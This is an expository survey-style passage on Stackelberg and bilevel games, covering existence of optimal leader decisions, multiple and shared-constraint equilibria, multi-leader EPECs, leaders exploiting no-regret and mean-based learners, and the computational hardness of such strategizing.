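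This happens because the graph of S, the set of all pairs (x, y) with y ∈ S(x), is not closed. The pairs (−1/k, 0) belong to the graph, but their limit (0, 0) does not. The problem also shows in the dual variable of xy ≤ 0, which equals k at x = −1/k and grows without limit as k increases.

If the followers' problems are convex with continuous data, the graph is closed when the dual variables stay bounded along every convergent sequence of such pairs. Slater's condition at every x ensures that they stay bounded, but the condition fails at x = 0 in the example.

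An optimal decision exists if the graph is closed, the leader's other constraints define a closed set, the leader's objective is continuous, and the feasible pairs with objective values below some level form a nonempty, bounded set. The toll can be arbitrarily large, but only tolls between about 0.11 and 0.89 bring the total time down to 0.9 or less, so an optimal toll exists. Wang also describes a simpler case, in which H and all constraints are linear and the leader's objective is quadratic. An optimum then exists whenever the game has a feasible point and the objective is bounded below on the feasible set.

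*Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* (2026) proves existence results for both optimistic and pessimistic leaders when each follower has several objectives.

### When the followers have several equilibria

If S(x) contains several equilibria, the optimistic version lets the leader choose among them. With one follower, the leader only chooses among responses that are equally good for the follower. The assumption is much stronger with several followers, because they may care which equilibrium occurs.

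Suppose two firms choose advertising budgets y1 and y2 between 0 and 1. Each wants to match the other's budget but loses business when the other spends more, so firm i minimises (yi − yj)²/2 + yj. Any pair of equal budgets is an equilibrium. Both firms would prefer that neither spend anything, since each firm's cost is then 0, compared with 1 when both budgets are 1.

The leader is a website that can sell advertising to two firms and must pay 0.5 to open. In the optimistic version, each firm spends 1 and the website earns 1.5. In the pessimistic version, the firms spend nothing, so the website should not open. The optimistic version assumes that the firms will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for both of them. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) uses this objection to argue that the leader should plan for the equilibrium that is worst for the leader.

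Shared constraints are a common source of multiple equilibria. Suppose two followers share a power line with a capacity of 1, and each minimises (yi − 1)²/2. Any split that uses the whole line is an equilibrium, because neither follower can take more while the other keeps their share. A leader who wants y1 to be large would get y1 = 1 in the optimistic version and y1 = 0 in the pessimistic one. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, notes that requiring the shared constraint to have the same dual variable for every follower can narrow the choice. In this example, each follower then gets half of the line, as they would under a single market price for capacity.

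Multiple equilibria are harmless if they make no difference to the leader. Suppose drivers pass through two towns in a row, each with a northern and a southern road, and use all four roads equally. Each driver might stay on the same side in both towns, or each might switch sides between them. The two cases have different route flows but the same road flows and total travel time. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games*, note that real networks usually have infinitely many equilibrium route flows, while the flow on each road is unique under mild conditions.

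### Global and local solutions in transport and electricity

Transport agencies face such problems when they choose tolls, road capacities or traffic signals. In electricity markets, the leader may be a large producer that anticipates how its bids affect prices, or an operator that sets prices for many customers.

A global solution is realistic when the equilibrium conditions are linear and the problem is not too large. The toll example needs only two binary variables, one for each complementarity pair. The methods for a linear follower, including special ordered sets, also work here, and the same warnings about big-M constants apply. *A Gauss-Seidel method for solving multi-leader-multi-follower games* (2024) uses binary variables this way for each leader's problem. Wei describes a way to find an equilibrium without choosing a big-M constant, by scaling the variables automatically. This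 method works less well in an MPEC, because combining the scaled variables with the leader's other constraints introduces nonconvex equations.

Li and colleagues think problems on large road networks cannot be solved exactly except in special cases. The KKT form needs too many binary variables, and a variational inequality amounts to infinitely many constraints, one for each v. Standard methods for computing the leader's gradient may require inverting matrices with hundreds of thousands of rows. Li and colleagues instead replace the equilibrium with a finite adjustment process, which they tested on networks with up to nearly 100,000 origin-destination pairs. This approach finds good local solutions but does not prove that they are globally optimal.

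A popular shortcut finds the leader's best decision for fixed traffic flows, updates the flows, and repeats until nothing changes. This solves a different game, because the leader no longer anticipates the followers' response. In the original duopoly, the procedure would end at the simultaneous-move outcome of 4 units each.

Researchers also settle for local solutions in electric vehicle charging. *Local Stackelberg equilibrium seeking in generalized aggregative games* (Fabiani, Tajeddini and colleagues, 2020) models a leader and a fleet of vehicles that share limited resources. It relaxes the complementarity conditions, much as Scholtes's method does, and solves a series of convex approximations.

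*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) gives a method that uses only first derivatives and works when the followers' game is smooth and strongly monotone. To bring the leader's gradient below ε with k followers, the method needs on the order of k²/ε^(6+α) gradient evaluations, where α can be arbitrarily small. Halving ε therefore multiplies this bound by at least 64. Even when the gradient is small, the leader may have a much better decision elsewhere.

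### Several leaders

If several leaders commit at the same time and the followers then respond, each leader faces an MPEC that depends on the other leaders' decisions. An equilibrium among the leaders solves an equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints (EPEC). Pang and Fukushima showed in 2005, using a game with two leaders and one follower, that such an equilibrium may not exist.

In their example, the leaders choose x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and the follower responds with y = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). The first leader minimises x1/2 + y, and the second minimises −x2/2 − y.

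The first leader's best choice is always x1 = 1 − x2, just enough to bring y down to zero. The second leader's best choice is x2 = 0 if x1 is below 1/2 and x2 = 1 if x1 is above 1/2. At x1 = 1/2, both 0 and 1 are optimal, but nothing between them is. No pair of decisions is stable, because if x2 is 0, the first leader picks 1 and the second leader then switches to 1, and if x2 is 1, the first leader picks 0 and the second leader switches back to 0.

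The second leader's cost is not convex in x2, which makes that leader's best choice jump from 0 to 1. Ties are not the cause, because the follower's response is unique and continuous. The usual existence proofs for Nash equilibria assume convexity, which rules out such jumps. Nonconvexity makes a single leader's best decision hard to find, and with several leaders it can also mean that no equilibrium exists.

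The most common algorithm solves each leader's MPEC in turn while holding the other leaders' decisions fixed. In this example it would cycle through (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) forever. When it does converge, the result is an equilibrium only if each MPEC has been solved globally. Wei suggests looking for an equilibrium in mixed strategies when the algorithm fails to converge. This example has one, in which the first leader plays 1/2 and the second plays 0 or 1 with equal probability.

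In *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games*, Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2014) identify a class of games in which the leaders do have an equilibrium. The part of each leader's cost that involves the followers' response must be the same for all leaders, and the remaining parts must have a potential function. Any global solution of a single MPEC is then an equilibrium among the leaders. If the second leader in the example minimised −x2/2 + y instead, the single MPEC would minimise x1/2 − x2/2 + y. Its solution is x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, where neither leader would gain by deviating.

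Electricity markets are a major application, because generating companies often trade in a forward market before competing in the spot market. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) reviews such models and finds that almost all existence results depend on the details of each model. Allaz and Vila, for instance, proved existence for two identical firms, and Su later extended the result to any number of firms with different costs.

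The 2012 paper also proposes a modified game that has an equilibrium under more general conditions. Each leader has a prediction of the followers' response, and no leader may make a change that would invalidate another leader's prediction. Every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the modified game, which can have others. In Pang and Fukushima's example, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 becomes an equilibrium because the second leader may no longer change the follower's response. In the original game, that leader would switch to x2 = 0 and lower its objective value from −0.5 to −1.

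## Does the Stackelberg value still hold when the follower learns over repeated play?

The Stackelberg value V is defined for a follower who knows the leader's commitment and immediately responds optimally. A burglar who watches a street for weeks and then picks the best house fits this assumption. The assumption fails if the burglar simply returns to houses that were profitable before, and the police can influence which houses those are.

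Suppose the leader and such a follower play the same finite game for T rounds, choosing their actions simultaneously in each round and adding up their payoffs over all rounds. The follower uses a learning algorithm, which turns the payoffs of earlier rounds into probabilities for its next action. The leader knows roughly how the follower learns and can plan ahead. Under mild conditions the leader can still earn almost V per round, and against some popular algorithms it can earn much more.

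### How a follower learns

Learning algorithms usually aim for low regret. Write rt(j) for what action j would pay the follower in round t, and bt for the action the follower actually takes. The follower's regret is

the largest value, over all actions j, of Σt [rt(j) − rt(bt)].

A follower who earned 60 when playing the best single action in every round would have earned 70 has a regret of 10. This comparison holds the leader's actions fixed, even though the leader might have acted differently if the follower had played differently. A no-regret learner is a follower whose expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the leader does, so its expected regret per round goes to zero.

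Always choosing the action with the highest total so far does not achieve this. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose payoffs alternate, so that the action with the higher total always yields 0 in the next round. The follower earns nothing, while either action alone would have earned about T/2. Every algorithm that does not randomise has this weakness, because an opponent who can predict the follower's choice can make that choice yield nothing.

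Multiplicative weights is a standard algorithm that does randomise. Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and h, and let Uj be the total that action j would have earned in all earlier rounds. The follower then picks action j with probability

(1 + η)^(Uj/h) / Σk (1 + η)^(Uk/h).

The number η is the learning rate. With η = 1 and h = 1, each payoff of 1 doubles an action's weight. Suppose the follower has two actions, one that would have given a payoff of 1 three times and one that would have done so once. Their weights are 8 and 2, so the follower picks the better one with probability 0.8. A smaller η makes the follower slower to react but harder to mislead. With n actions and η = √(ln n / T), the expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln n / T). For three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.02.

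The EXP3 algorithm adapts multiplicative weights to followers who see only the payoff of the action they took. It divides each observed payoff by the follower's probability of choosing that action, which makes the estimated totals correct on average.

These algorithms rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call such algorithms mean-based. Formally, if one action's total is more than γT below another's, a mean-based learner picks it with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Common versions of multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based.

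### Securing almost V

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that the leader can earn almost V per round against any no-regret learner. In the two-by-two game from the section on mixed commitments, V is 3.5, but this value depends on the follower choosing Right when indifferent at the equal mix. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) points out that a learning algorithm need not break ties in the leader's favour.

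As before, the leader can avoid the tie by playing Up slightly less often, this time with probability 1/2 − δ in every round. Right then pays the follower 2δ more than Left on average, so every round of Left adds 2δ to the follower's expected regret. If that regret is at most R in total, the follower plays Left in at most R/(2δ) rounds on average. The leader earns 3.5 − δ in a round of Right and 2 less in a round of Left, which gives an expected total of at least

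(3.5 − δ)T − R/δ.

With 10,000 rounds, R = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is 33,000, or 3.3 per round. As T grows, R/T goes to zero, so the leader can use a smaller δ and get as close to 3.5 per round as desired.

The same argument works in any game where the leader can make the desired response strictly best. Deng and colleagues ensure this by assuming that no follower action has a substitute, meaning another action or mixture of other actions that always does at least as well. The leader does not need to know which no-regret algorithm the follower uses.

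### A game in which the leader earns more than V

A leader who changes actions over time can sometimes do better than the Stackelberg value. In the following game from Deng and colleagues, the leader picks the row, each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

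To find V, let p be the probability of Up. The follower then expects (1 + ε)p − 1 from Left, 1 − 2p from Middle and 0 from Right. Middle is best when p is below 1/2, and the leader gets −2. Right is best when p is between 1/2 and 1/(1 + ε), and the leader gets 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. Left is best for larger p, and the leader gets 0. So V is 0.

Suppose the leader plays Up for the first half of the rounds and Down for the second half. The next table shows the results over 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.1 if the follower always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far.

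| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Leader earns | Follower earns | Totals of Left, Middle and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The leader earns 0.9 per round, although no fixed commitment earns more than 0. Middle would give the follower 1 in each of the last 450 rounds, but Middle's total is still negative because of its losses in the first half. That total reaches Right's only when the game ends.

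For a general ε, the leader earns about 1 − ε per round. Deng and colleagues let ε shrink as the game gets longer, so the leader's average payoff gets arbitrarily close to 1. The same plan works against any mean-based learner.

Multiplicative weights follows the table only approximately, because it still mixes between actions whose totals are close. To apply the formula here, we add 1 to each of the follower's payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 2. With the learning rate given earlier, the leader's plan gives the leader about 0.26 per round over 1,000 rounds and about 0.87 per round over a million. Both exceed V, but the leader needs a long game to get the full benefit.

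The follower has no regret at the end of this game. They earned 50 − 50 + 0 = 0 in total, and the best single action would also have earned 0. But the follower would have gained 450 by playing Middle in every round in which they played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of missed gain. It is

the largest value, over all rules π, of Σt [rt(π(bt)) − rt(bt)],

where π assigns a replacement to each action and may leave some unchanged. In the example, the best rule replaces Right with Middle and leaves Left alone, so the swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one.

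### When V is an upper limit

A no-swap-regret learner keeps swap regret per round close to zero in the long run. Deng and colleagues proved that the leader can earn at most V per round against such a follower, plus an amount that vanishes as T grows.

The proof groups the rounds by the follower's action. For example, it treats the leader's actions in all the rounds where the follower played Right as a single mixed strategy. If Right is a best response to this mixture, the leader's average in those rounds is at most V, because V is the most any mixture can earn against a best response. If Right is not a best response, the follower could gain by replacing it in those rounds, which adds to swap regret. In the three-action game, the leader's whole profit came from rounds of this second kind.

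Hartline uses this argument to show that if the follower's swap regret is r per round, the leader's average payoff is at most V + Cr, where C depends on the game and can be very large. In Hartline's example, the leader earns 1 from Up-Left and 0 from everything else, while the follower earns ε from Up-Right and 0 from everything else. V is 0, because the follower prefers Right whenever the leader might play Up. But with ε = 0.01, a follower who tolerates a regret of 0.005 per round may play Left while the leader plays Up half the time, which gives the leader 0.5 per round. It can therefore take many rounds before the bound keeps the leader's average payoff close to V.

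Blum and Mansour showed how to build a no-swap-regret algorithm from ordinary no-regret algorithms. The follower runs one copy of an algorithm for each action, and each copy outputs probabilities over the actions. The follower then finds probabilities p such that picking a copy according to p, and then an action according to that copy's output, gives each action the same probability as p does. The follower plays p and sends each copy the round's payoffs, multiplied by that copy's probability. Each copy therefore learns which action would have been best in the rounds when the follower played that copy's action. In the three-action game, the copy for Right would learn from the rounds of Down that Middle has a higher payoff, without counting all of Middle's earlier losses.

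This slows learning only a little. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline bounds the swap regret per round by 2√(n ln n / T), where n is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.036, compared with 0.021 for the ordinary regret of multiplicative weights.

V is also an upper limit against every no-regret learner in two kinds of game. One is games where the follower has only two actions. The only swap rules that change anything are then to replace both actions with the first, replace both with the second, or exchange them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so no regret implies no swap regret. In the two-by-two game, the leader can therefore earn at most 3.5 per round in the long run.

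The other kind is a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret follower earns at least about as much as the best single action would have earned against the leader's average mix, and the leader gets the rest. So the leader would have done at least as well by committing to that average mix from the start. In the earlier game with three targets and two guards, the best commitment limits the defender's loss to 1 per round, and no patrol schedule can do better in the long run against a no-regret attacker.

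Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved a converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If an algorithm can have swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs over T rounds, then in some game the leader earns at least VT + R/2 against it. In the game they construct, the leader has 2^n actions when the follower has n. No-swap-regret algorithms are therefore exactly the ones that hold the leader to V in every finite game. Other algorithms may still do so in a particular game, as they do in constant-sum games.

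### Selling to a buyer who learns

Braverman and colleagues found the same weakness earlier in a pricing problem. They cite evidence that bidding on the search engine Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning, and ask how a seller could exploit this.

In their example, a seller offers one item per round to the same buyer, who values it at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. The buyer draws a new value every round. A fixed price earns the seller at most 1/4 per round on average, and prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve this.

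The seller can earn more by giving the item away for the first T/2 rounds and then charging 1. The buyer must choose between bidding 0, which never wins, and bidding 1, which always wins. A mean-based buyer keeps separate totals for each value and bids 1 as long as this has paid off overall:

- With value 1, the buyer never loses by bidding 1 and continues to the end.
- With value 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second, so the total only reaches zero at the end.
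- With value 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 per round and then loses 3/4, so the total reaches zero after 2T/3 rounds and the buyer stops.

The seller therefore sells at price 1 in every round from T/2 to 2T/3, and in half of the rounds after that. These two periods each bring in T/6, for a total of T/3 instead of T/4. With more bidding options, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's expected value, which is T/2 in the example. A single selling scheme achieves this for every distribution of values.

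This scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to them. If the buyer never does so, the seller can still earn 7T/24 in the example by letting low bids win only after the first third of the game. When the buyer's value is 1/2, they switch to the lower bid as soon as it can win. When their value is 1, they keep bidding 1/2 to the end, because that higher bid has performed better in the rounds so far.

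Braverman and colleagues also give a no-regret algorithm that limits the seller to the revenue from the best fixed price. It compares the buyer's results with those of each fixed bid and with those of playing as the buyer would have with a lower value. In the example, the buyer with value 1/2 would notice that the buyer with value 1/4 had stopped overpaying.

The follower's private value makes this a Bayesian game. Mansour and colleagues show that in such games, a leader who changes actions over time can earn more than the Stackelberg value against a follower who runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type. Their stronger condition, polytope swap regret, treats the follower's plan for all types as a single choice and limits the leader to the Stackelberg value of the Bayesian game. However, the running time of their algorithm grows with the number of such plans, which is n^K for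 K types with n actions each.

For a leader with a budget, *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) replaces V with a benchmark in which the leader's commitment can have several phases. A leader without a budget needs only one phase.

### Several followers who learn

The leader may not be able to secure even V against two or more learning followers. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows this with games in which the leader has only one action. One follower chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. Each follower earns 1 at Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 0 otherwise.

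Suppose the leader earns 1 at Bottom-Right, −1 at Bottom-Left and 0 elsewhere. Bottom-Right is the best of the followers' equilibria for the leader, so the optimistic value is 1. But two no-regret followers who start at Top-Left may stay there forever, since neither would gain by switching alone, and the leader would then earn 0.

This could simply mean that the optimistic version assumes too much about the followers, so D'Andrea also tests the pessimistic version. The leader's payoff is now 1 at Top-Right, −1 at Bottom-Left and 0 at the other two outcomes. In every Nash equilibrium between the followers, the leader's expected payoff is 0. Yet the followers may cycle through Top-Left, Bottom-Right and Bottom-Left, which gives the leader an average of −1/3. Neither follower has any swap regret. For example, when the first follower plays Bottom, the second plays Left and Right equally often,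 so Top would have given the first follower the same average payoff.

The followers' average play over the cycle is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because both react to the same history, which correlates their actions even if they never communicate. D'Andrea therefore defines the correlated Stackelberg value as the leader's payoff from the best mix, assuming the followers will reach the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the leader. The leader can secure almost this much per round against no-swap-regret followers by playing that mix every time. In the second example the correlated value is −1/3, so the followers' learning can't leave the leader worse off in the long run than the cycle does. Followers who have no regret but may have swap regret can reach a larger set of outcomes, so the leader's guarantee can be lower.

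The leader may also gain by changing actions over time, even if each follower separately has no swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two followers each try to match the leader's choice of 0 or 1, and the leader wants the followers to differ from each other. Both followers use Blum and Mansour's algorithm. If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, both followers choose 0 and 1 with nearly equal probability and differ about half the time. If the leader draws each action at random from a fixed distribution, one number comes up more often by chance. Both followers then become more likely to choose that number, so they differ less often.

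The proven advantage of alternating is only about 0.00001 per round, but it does not vanish as T grows. The leader does not exceed the optimistic value of 1. The example shows only that a changing plan can beat every fixed mix against these algorithms.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that remove this advantage. In every round, the followers compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game that corrects for past play's drift from the set of outcomes they want to allow. This set consists of averages of cases in which the leader commits to a mixed strategy and the followers play a Nash equilibrium in response. The distance from the set shrinks at least as fast as √(2/T). In an extended version, each follower switches to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm if it detects signs that another has stopped cooperating.

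Finding a Nash equilibrium every round takes a lot of computation, but in general the followers cannot avoid work of this kind. Collina and colleagues prove this by adding a leader to an arbitrary two-player game. The leader can either do nothing and earn 0, or name one player and one alternative action and earn whatever that player would gain by switching to it. The leader can therefore profit whenever the two players are not at a Nash equilibrium. Algorithms that keep this profit near zero must find approximate Nash equilibria, which is a PPAD-complete problem. A single follower can get full protection from Blum and Mansour's algorithm, which requires much less computation.

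### Whether the follower should want protection

Holding the leader to V is not always best for the follower. In the three-action game, the follower earned 0 in total while the leader exploited them, and would also have earned 0 on average if the leader had committed to an equal mix of Up and Down. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) cites settings in contract theory where both players do better if the follower uses an algorithm that the leader can manipulate.

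Multiplicative weights can still be a poor choice for the follower. In some games, another algorithm does at least as well against every possible leader and better against some, according to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025). *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) reports that no algorithm improves on a no-swap-regret algorithm in this way.

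Arunachaleswaran and colleagues treat the follower's choice of algorithm as a commitment. The follower announces an algorithm before the first round, and the leader then plans the best sequence of actions against it, so the follower moves first in a larger Stackelberg game. If the follower knows only the probabilities of the leader's possible payoffs and considers only no-regret algorithms, the follower can find the best one in polynomial time. This is surprising because the one-shot problem of committing against an opponent of unknown type is NP-hard. If the follower may use any algorithm, the known method is efficient only when the game is small or the leader has few possible types.

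The leader can compute the Stackelberg value V in polynomial time, but finding the best sequence of actions against a mean-based follower is a control problem and can be much harder.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) studies games with no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises). It shows that in almost all of these games, if both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, at least one would earn more by giving up learning and committing to their Stackelberg strategy.

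## Can the learning itself be written into the program?

A leader who knows the follower's learning rule can write the whole repeated game as one optimisation program. The program contains a copy of the rule for every round, so it can be thousands of times larger than the program for a single commitment. Two proofs, from 2025 and 2026, show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method always comes close to the leader's best plan.

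### One copy of the rule per round

Multiplicative weights needs only n numbers from the past. These are the totals Utj that each follower action j would have earned before round t, and together they form the state of the game. The leader's mix xt changes the state, and the state determines the follower's next mix yt. The leader's program is:

maximise Σt Σi Σj Rij xti ytj over all xt, yt and Ut, subject to, for every round t,

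xt1 + … + xtm = 1 and xt ≥ 0,

U1j = 0 and Ut+1,j = Utj + Σi Cij xti for every j,

ytj = exp(ηUtj) / Σk exp(ηUtk) for every j.

(The exponential is the earlier formula with the learning rate on a different scale.) The program needs no KKT conditions because its last line gives the follower's response directly, as in the implicit form. The response still solves an optimisation problem, since yt is the mix that maximises

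Σj Utj ytj − (1/η) Σj ytj ln ytj.

The second term rewards spreading probability over several actions. It also makes the objective strictly concave, so the follower has only one best mix, and the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide.

In the three-action game from the previous section, Right always pays the follower 0, so only the totals of Left and Middle vary. With pt as the probability of Up, and Lt and Mt as these two totals, the program is:

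maximise Σt [(2 − 4pt) ytR − 2ytM], subject to

0 ≤ pt ≤ 1, Lt+1 = Lt + (1 + ε)pt − 1, Mt+1 = Mt + 1 − 2pt,

where ytM and ytR are exp(ηMt) and 1, each divided by exp(ηLt) + exp(ηMt) + 1. The program is nonconvex, because the objective multiplies pt by ytR and the follower's mix is a nonlinear function of all earlier decisions.

### A follower who best-responds to past play

As η grows, the follower puts more and more probability on the action with the highest total. In the limit the follower always plays that action, a rule that game theorists call fictitious play. Its program has the same structure as DOBSS, with one copy of the follower's variables for each round instead of each type:

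maximise Σt Σi Σj Rij ztij, subject to, for every round t,

U1j = 0 and Ut+1,j = Utj + Σi Cij xti for every j,

0 ≤ at − Utj ≤ Mt(1 − ytj) for every j,

yt1 + … + ytn = 1 and ytj ∈ {0, 1},

Σi ztij = ytj, Σj ztij = xti and ztij ≥ 0.

Here a_t is the highest total, and y_tj = 1 means the follower plays j. A valid big-M constant is M_t = (t − 1)d, where d is the largest difference between two of the follower's payoffs in the same row. M_t grows with t, so the relaxation is weaker in later rounds.

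In the two-by-two game from the section on mixed commitments, Left's total is the number of times the leader has played Up, and Right's is the number of times the leader has played Down. Suppose the game lasts four rounds and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Playing Down, Up, Down, Up keeps the follower on Right throughout and earns the leader 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 14. Playing Up, Down, Up, Down earns 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both plans use each action twice, so they are identical in a program for a single commitment.

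The program above breaks ties in the leader's favor. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) instead has the follower take whichever tied action comes first on a fixed list. If the leader plays one action per round and the payoffs are whole numbers, the program can include this rule by requiring the chosen action to score at least 1 more than every earlier action on the list. With Left first on the list, the leader's best plan in the four-round game is Down, Down, Up, Up, which earns 12.

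### Why one linear program per action is no longer enough

The table compares the programs for a game with m leader actions and n follower actions over T rounds. The last column gives the number of variables for the three-action game over 1,000 rounds.

| Program | Continuous variables | Binary variables | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commitment, merged linear program | mn | 0 | 6 |
| Multiplicative weights | T(m + 2n) | 0 | 8,000 |
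| Fictitious play | T(m + n + 1 + mn) | Tn | 15,000 |

For a single commitment, fixing the follower's action leaves a linear program, and there are only n actions to try. Against fictitious play, the program becomes linear only after the follower's action is fixed in every round, and there are n^T such sequences, or about 10^477 in the example. The rounds cannot be solved separately either, because the leader may earn nothing in one round to set up a large gain in a later one. In the three-action game, the leader uses the first half of the rounds to lower Middle's total.

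Dynamic programming helps if the leader has few actions and plays a pure strategy in each round. The follower's totals then depend only on how often the leader has used each action, not on the order. With two leader actions and 1,000 rounds, there are 500,500 possible pairs of counts before the last round is played. Working backwards through them gives the exact optimum against multiplicative weights or fictitious play. With ten leader actions, there are about 3 × 10^23 combinations, which is too many for this method.

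### The control version

For long games, Deng and colleagues replace the rounds with continuous time. They divide the follower's totals by T, so the game runs from time 0 to time 1 and the state traces a path that starts at zero. A mean-based follower almost always plays the action with the highest total, unless totals are close. The state space therefore splits into n regions, one for each follower action.

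The leader's plan is a list of steps (x1, s1), …, (xk, sk), where xi is a mix and si is the share of the game for which the leader plays it. The shares add up to 1. Step i changes each follower action's total by si times that action's expected payoff against xi. If the step stays in the region of action j, the leader earns si times the expected payoff from xi against j. A step that crosses a boundary counts as two steps.

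Let W be the least upper bound on what such a plan can earn. Deng and colleagues prove that, in a long enough game, a leader who fixes the plan in advance can get arbitrarily close to W per round against any mean-based follower. No such plan can guarantee more than W against all mean-based followers.

Three observations simplify the search. Only differences between totals matter, so the state needs n − 1 numbers. The leader's payoff is linear within a region, so consecutive steps in the same region can be merged into one. If a path returns to its starting point, or to a multiple of it further from the origin, the leader can repeat the path and earn its average payoff in the long run.

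In the earlier plan for the three-action game, the leader played Up for half the game and then Down. The follower stays on Left for the first (1 + ε)/2 of the game, so this part merges into a single step with p = 1/(1 + ε). This step leaves Left's total at 0 and lowers Middle's to −(1 − ε)/2. In the second step, the leader plays Down for the remaining (1 − ε)/2 while the follower plays Right. Middle's total returns to 0 as the game ends, and the leader has earned 2 × (1 − ε)/2 = 1 − ε, as before.

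Deng and colleagues conjecture that a path of at most n steps is enough, either starting from the origin or repeating. They leave open how to solve the control problem, even with a slow algorithm. For multiplicative weights in continuous time, Assos and colleagues write down the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which balances an action's immediate payoff against its effect on the best payoff still available. Its unknown is a function of n totals and the time left, so tabulating it on a grid quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

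### Hardness against multiplicative weights

The 2024 paper by Assos and colleagues also contains a first hardness result, for fictitious play with a leader who plays one action per round. Its proof uses the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Unless P = NP, no method can get within a fraction ε of the best total in time polynomial in the game's size, T and 1/ε. But the proof only shows that it is hard to tell a best total of T from one of at most T − 1, a negligible difference in a long game. Fictitious play is also not a no-regret rule.

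Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) removed both limitations in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. They prove that, unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in T always finds a plan within cT of the best one against multiplicative weights. The leader again plays one action per round. The result holds for any fixed α and β in (0, 1], where the learning rate is η = 1/T^(1−α) and each player has at most T^β actions. If η were 0, the follower would never adapt and the problem would be easy.

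The proof uses a travelling salesman problem in which every road between two cities is worth 1 or 2, and the goal is to find the most valuable round trip through all N cities. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a trip worth more than 1067/1068 of the best value.

In the corresponding game, the leader plays a road in each round. The follower has one action for each road, and that action's total rises by 1 whenever the leader plays the road. If the follower is playing the road from A to B, the leader can earn that road's value by playing a road that leaves B. If the leader has played A–B for k rounds and then switches to B–C, the follower stays on A–B for almost k more rounds, until the total for B–C catches up. The leader earns the value of A–B in each of those rounds.

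The follower also has two actions per city, where one counts arrivals and the other counts departures. Each action starts k points behind but gains 2 points at a time, so it takes the lead if the leader arrives at the city, or leaves it, more than about k times. From then on the leader earns almost nothing. The best plan therefore follows a round trip and earns about k times the trip's value. Since Nk = T, losing a fixed fraction of the trip's value means losing a fixed amount per round.

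In an ordinary game all totals start at zero, so the city actions would not start behind. Assos and colleagues therefore give the leader an idle action that creates the necessary differences between the totals. They also add copies of the follower's actions that earn the leader nothing. The follower plays these copies until the leader has idled for most of the game, so the leader cannot earn anything substantial before then.

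### Hardness against mean-based followers

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* extends the result to every fixed deterministic mean-based rule that reacts quickly enough. The follower almost abandons an action once its total payoff trails another action's by γT, and this threshold must grow more slowly than T^(1−ζ) for some fixed ζ > 0. Multiplicative weights meets this condition at the learning rates in the 2025 theorem. The task is now easier, because the leader may mix in every round and the method only has to come close to the payoff of the best plan that doesn't mix, but no polynomial-time method can do this unless P = NP.

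This proof starts from the puzzle about N people, some of whom are enemies. The leader has one set-up action and two actions per person, "activate" and "harvest". The leader earns 1 by harvesting a person while the follower plays that person's reward action, and earns nothing otherwise. If the leader has played the set-up action Nk times, the follower's totals are:

- 0 for a neutral action,
- activations of v − harvests of v − k for v's reward action,
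- activations of v − 1.5k for v's alarm, and
- activations of u + activations of v − 1.5k for the joint alarm of two enemies u and v.

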